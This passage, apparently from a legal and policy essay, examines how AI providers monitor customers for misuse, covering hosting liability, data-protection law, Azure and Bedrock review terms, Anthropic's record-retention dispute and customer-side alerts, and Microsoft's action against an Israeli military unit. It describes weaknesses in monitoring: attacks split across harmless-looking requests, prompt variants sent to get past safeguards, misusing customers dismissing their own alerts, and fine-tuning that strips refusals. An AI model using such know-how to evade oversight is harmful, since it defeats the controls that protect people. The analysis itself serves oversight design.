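All of this assumes that an AI provider could claim the exemption. Javadi and colleagues doubted that it could, because a provider offers models that classify and predict, which is more than passive storage. Cobbe and Singh argued more firmly that providers lack protection from liability for their customers' illegal activity.

The wording of Article 6 supports them. It covers services that consist of storing information their users provide. A customer provides the photograph but pays for the analysis, which the provider's model produces. Any storage may last only seconds. The exemption fits better where a provider keeps files a customer has uploaded, so one company could be a host for only part of its business.

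A case about Coyote, an app that collects drivers' reports of roadside checks and passes them on to other drivers, supports the same conclusion. In June 2026 the Court held that a service which uses an algorithm to determine whether, how and in what order to rebroadcast information has control over that information and cannot claim the exemption (CJEU, *Information society services*, 2026). The Court left it to the French court to apply this to Coyote. According to the law firm De Bandt, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had gone further and considered that the algorithm generated a new body of information from the drivers' reports. A language model that writes a paragraph in answer to a question is a much clearer case of generating new information.

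Ershad Tavanadoost's student thesis, *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), concludes that generative AI doesn't fit the existing categories and proposes a new one. Until legislators create that category or the Court rules on an AI service, the better view is that analyzing or generating content is not hosting.

Lacking the exemption does not in itself make a provider liable, because a claimant still has to show that the provider broke another law. It also weakens the case for avoiding knowledge of misuse, since a provider that never had the exemption can't lose it by monitoring. Knowledge could still count against the provider under those other laws, for instance if a prosecutor has to prove that it knowingly assisted a crime.

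### Would a legal duty to monitor help?

Javadi and colleagues thought legislation might one day require providers to monitor, which could also solve the consent problem. One GDPR exception allows the processing of sensitive data when necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, under an EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A statute requiring monitoring could provide that legal basis, and the provider would no longer have to find the people in the pictures and ask for their consent.

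But a statute that merely permitted monitoring, with safeguards, could serve the same purpose as one that required it. The UK, whose version of the GDPR has the same exception, already has a similar law. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows the processing of sensitive data when this is necessary to prevent or detect an unlawful act, serves a substantial public interest, and must be done without consent so as not to defeat its purpose. A provider could argue that asking everyone in a suspect customer's images for consent would alert the customer. It could not use this provision to look for uses that break its terms but not the law.

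A duty to monitor would also conflict with Article 8's ban on general monitoring, but the ban protects AI services only if they are hosts. The law firm Simkins draws a similar consequence from the Coyote ruling for platforms that control information by algorithm, in *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026). Doubts about whether AI services are hosts therefore make it easier for legislators to require monitoring from AI providers than from ordinary web hosts.

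No EU, UK or US law in force in late 2026 seems to place a general duty on AI providers to monitor their customers for misuse, although some laws come close to doing so.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Monitoring customers is one way to do this, but the Act does not explicitly require it, and these rules do not apply to a company that sells only face recognition. The Act's rules for high-risk systems include monitoring after sale, but mainly to check how the system performs and whether it still complies.

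The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. It is aimed mainly at search engines and services where users encounter one another's content. Some chatbots are covered, and ministers have taken steps to cover more, but a service that sends its results only to the customer who requested them does not fit easily into either category.

New York has a narrower duty. Since November 2025, operators of AI companions (chatbots that simulate a personal relationship) have had to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts. The duty involves examining conversations, but it is meant to protect the user. It falls on the companion's operator, which is often a customer of the company that made the model.

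US federal law gives providers more freedom than EU law does to examine users' communications. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to these communications, but de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and the protection of the provider's own rights and property. Providers usually try to obtain consent through their privacy policies, though lawyers often question whether that is sufficient. The important difference from the GDPR is that an American provider can rely on the consent of the user who sent a photograph, without also getting consent from the strangers in it. The Act also lets a provider alert the authorities if it reasonably believes that somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

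American legislators have preferred duties to report over duties to search. Online services must report child sexual abuse material that they detect, but they don't have to look for it. This is partly because the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and a court may attribute a company's search to the government if officials encouraged it enough. Appeals courts have upheld the reporting law because, as one of them put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given AI developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Its successor, SB 53, also relies on incident reports and published safety plans.

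De Mello Barreto warns that a duty only to report may discourage companies from looking, the same incentive that Javadi and colleagues described in EU law. A company could even make itself unable to look. Meta reports abuse material it finds on public Facebook feeds, but it can't detect any in WhatsApp messages, which it encrypts by default. AI companies could do something similar by running their models on users' devices or developing ways to compute on encrypted data.

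## Keeping records, reviewing flags and cutting off a customer

Many AI providers offer business customers a milder version of this, called zero data retention. The provider can screen each request for misuse while processing it, but does not store the content afterwards. This rules out most comparisons of content over time, including the daily count of different faces.

### Terms at Azure and Bedrock

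Microsoft hosts its own and other companies' models on its Azure cloud, and Amazon does the same on a service called Bedrock. According to Microsoft's documentation, last revised in October 2025 and still online in May 2026, software on Azure looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of the terms. It may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers for review. By default an automated system, often another AI model, reviews the sample without storing it. Microsoft employees carry out further reviews when necessary, and Microsoft stores prompts and answers for these. The employees can read only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval.

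Some Microsoft customers can apply for an exemption from prompt storage and human review. Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. Microsoft may also ask the customer to accept human review to reduce the risk of further limits. A wrongly flagged customer has a good reason to agree, but Microsoft has no stored prompts to check the flag against when it appears.

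On Bedrock the rules depend on the model. The table compares Azure's terms with those in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* as they stood in October 2026. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

| | What the host stores for monitoring | Who reviews it | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Prompts and answers for human review | Automated systems, then Microsoft employees if necessary | Approved customers: no storage or human review |
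| Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers can request zero data retention |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, and possibly AWS employees if flagged | Zero data retention until December 31, 2026 for customers eligible for a new Anthropic program |

The honest customer that sends 10,000 coding requests a day gets about 70 false flags daily. After 30 days, AWS would hold about 2,100 of this customer's requests under the rule for OpenAI's models, which stores only flagged traffic, and 300,000 under the rule for Fable, which stores all traffic. Storing everything intrudes far more on people who have done nothing wrong. But a misuser who divides an attack into harmless-looking steps may never trigger a flag, and then only the full record would contain those steps.

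If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask how it is using the service. It may suspend customers that break the terms or don't reply. Asking before suspending is fair, given how many flags are false. However, AWS emails the address on the account, which in a small company may belong to somebody who has left. A provider that takes false flags seriously would try a second contact before suspending a customer for not replying. Asking also alerts a guilty customer that the provider has noticed something.

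### The dispute over 30 days of records

Anthropic's rule for its model Claude Fable 5 set off the main dispute of 2026 about monitoring records. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days' storage of everything customers sent to the model and everything it returned, whichever platform they used. Customers with zero data retention agreements could keep them for older models but not for Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the reason, which is again that attacks can be spread over many requests. Someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic also restricted access to the records. Its employees could open a conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The few approved reviewers could not copy or export anything, and a log they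 could not alter recorded each time they looked. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer.

This is a good argument for storing some data, but it doesn't justify 30 days in particular. A patient attacker can take longer than a month, and signs of a stolen key might show up within hours. Anthropic did not publish figures on how much misuse it would miss if it kept data for a shorter period.

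Customers who used the model through Amazon also had reason to be confused about where their data would go. Anthropic said on its page that data retained through Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment. But in its launch announcement, AWS told customers that they had to let it share their data with the model's provider, and that Anthropic required human review. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that Amazon had given up its neutrality and that "the broker is now a passthrough." By October, AWS was saying that it stored and processed the data itself and did not share it with the models' makers.

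Regulated businesses objected most. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. As a general statement about the GDPR, this is too strong, because the law allows a company to store personal data if it has a legal basis and keeps them no longer than necessary. The practical objections are more convincing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business has to notify its own customers and update contracts when it adds another firm to those holding its data. Some businesses also work under rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not be allowed to see them.

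On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it describes as a way to find patterns across requests without requiring customers to let their provider keep sensitive content (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI was testing it with early customers and planned to start rolling it out in September.

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. The records would stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and Anthropic's automated systems would analyse them there. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention after all.

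Anthropic had mostly changed who keeps the records, although CX Today's headline suggests that it had dropped the requirement to keep them. As The Stack reported, customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor. "Zero data retention" now meant that the provider retained nothing, even though a complete record existed.

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. By then it worked on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet on Microsoft's Foundry, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. All other customers remained under the June rule. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a 30-day minimum for Fable 5 and its successors, including the newest, Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could still get the temporary exemption for their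 internal business applications, and Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

### If the customer reviews its own alerts

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an automated system scans a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of a stolen key or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the alert and looks up the conversations in its own storage, where nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read them. The team then reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

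This should work well against a thief. Somebody might steal a bank's key on Friday and use it over the weekend to look for weaknesses in other companies' networks, making requests that look alarming only when seen together. The bank's staff can see at once that none of their colleagues made the requests, which an Anthropic employee could only guess, and they have a strong reason to replace the key. The system should also help against a dishonest employee, unless that person works in the security team. But the customer needs to have such a team, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

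Relying on the customer to investigate alerts and keep the records works badly if the customer is the misuser. A company that tracks dissidents for a government would receive the alert about its own activity. It could then report that the alert was false and change its methods, and it would hold the only copy of the evidence.

Anthropic has some protection against this. It offers the system only to eligible organisations, and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for a hacking group. It can also screen individual requests as they arrive. But restricting eligibility is a form of vetting and has the same weaknesses, and screening single requests misses the patterns across requests that led Anthropic to require storage. If Anthropic has to rely on the customer's report to learn what happened, the arrangement protects much less against a customer that misuses the system than against someone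 else misusing the customer's account.

OpenAI's design deals with this problem better. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI also gets a short signal with the category and severity of the suspected activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A dishonest customer can't remove that signal by closing the alert. But OpenAI has to act without seeing the content. A legitimate security firm might trigger the same signal as a criminal, and to clear its name it may have to share the confidential material that zero data retention was meant to protect. Sharing is voluntary, but a customer facing suspension may feel it has little choice.

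A provider could combine the two approaches by letting the customer handle isolated alerts and asking for an independent reviewer when serious ones recur. The customer could choose the reviewer from an agreed list, so that only someone qualified to see privileged documents would review them. This would cost money and take time, but such cases should be rare.

Neither company's arrangement removes data protection duties towards the people in the records. If a hospital's prompts include a patient's details, the patient may not care whose cloud account stores those details for the month.

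### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft had to deal with a customer accused of deliberately misusing its services. On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. Microsoft announced a review on August 15, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using.

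Microsoft had not discovered this by itself. In May 2025 it had announced that an earlier review found no evidence of the ministry breaking Microsoft's terms. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

The new review did not examine the ministry's content either. Microsoft searched its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. These records are close to the billing records that Javadi and colleagues had in mind, but here they helped to confirm an allegation that Microsoft had not used them to raise. A defence ministry that stores a great deal of data in the Netherlands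 might be keeping backups or satellite pictures, so the amount of storage becomes suspicious only when somebody has explained what it might contain.

The limit on what Microsoft examined was partly its own choice. Smith's statement that Microsoft does not access customers' content applies to "this type of investigation", and Azure's terms for AI models let employees read flagged prompts. The choice was defensible, because a company that opened a government's files whenever a newspaper made an accusation would soon lose the trust of its other customers, many of whom store other people's private data. But it meant that Microsoft depended on outsiders to tell it what was in the files.

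The case is an imperfect test of AI monitoring because the main allegation concerned storage. A provider whose model transcribes or translates each call handles the content directly and could screen it, which a storage company normally doesn't do. But the alerts that Anthropic introduced in 2026 would have helped little here, because they go to the customer for review, and the customer was the ministry.

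Microsoft's action fits the weaker duty to act on reports of misuse, which depends on somebody finding out and complaining. The military unit was prominent enough to attract investigative journalists, and Smith wrote that many employees cared about the subject. A small, little-known surveillance firm would probably not get the same attention from journalists or employees.

Smith's message also shows that a provider can suspend some of a customer's services and keep supplying others. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Cutting off only the services involved in the misuse does less damage to people who depend on the customer's other work and makes a mistake easier to correct.

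### Customers who go elsewhere

The suspension may have come too late to affect the recordings. *The Guardian* reported in September that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If this is right, the seven weeks between the article and Microsoft's decision gave the customer plenty of time to move its data. Microsoft could have frozen the account immediately, but then it would have been acting against a government based on a press report, before checking its own records.

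A customer that is cut off can move to a competitor, but it has to transfer its data, rebuild software that relied on the old provider's AI services, and answer any questions the new provider asks. This may deter a fraudster with a stolen credit card, but a defence ministry has the resources to do it. Providers could warn one another about customers they have suspended, but then a company suspended by mistake might be shut out everywhere.

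A customer can also stop using hosted models. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can use one without sending requests to its maker. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines how far controls on AI use reach in these conditions, and rates twenty methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how ready they are. Fifteen are based on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only when the deployer (whoever runs the model for its users) cooperates and the users have low to medium capabilities. Ansari rates no method as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

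The ratings rely heavily on one researcher's judgement of material from four vendors. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Still, the result about states doesn't depend much on fine distinctions between ratings. Microsoft can observe a ministry's requests and turn off the service if the ministry rents a model from Microsoft, but a ministry that runs an open model on its own servers controls all the records, even though it is the organisation that most needs watching.

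Ansari also finds that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can remove a model's built-in safeguards but can leave controls outside the model in place. A host can still suspend the account of a customer who has trained the model to stop refusing requests. This only helps when a host is running the model, and Ansari concludes from earlier research that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave the use of open-weight models ungoverned.

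Many customers buy AI as a service because they lack the hardware and expertise to run a model privately, or don't want to acquire them. A provider therefore has some influence over a small firm that can't easily run its own model, but that influence shrinks as developers compress capable models to run on consumer hardware. A customer could also run its own model on rented servers. The server company would know who was paying and how much computing power the account used, but it normally wouldn't see the photographs going in or the faces the model found in them.
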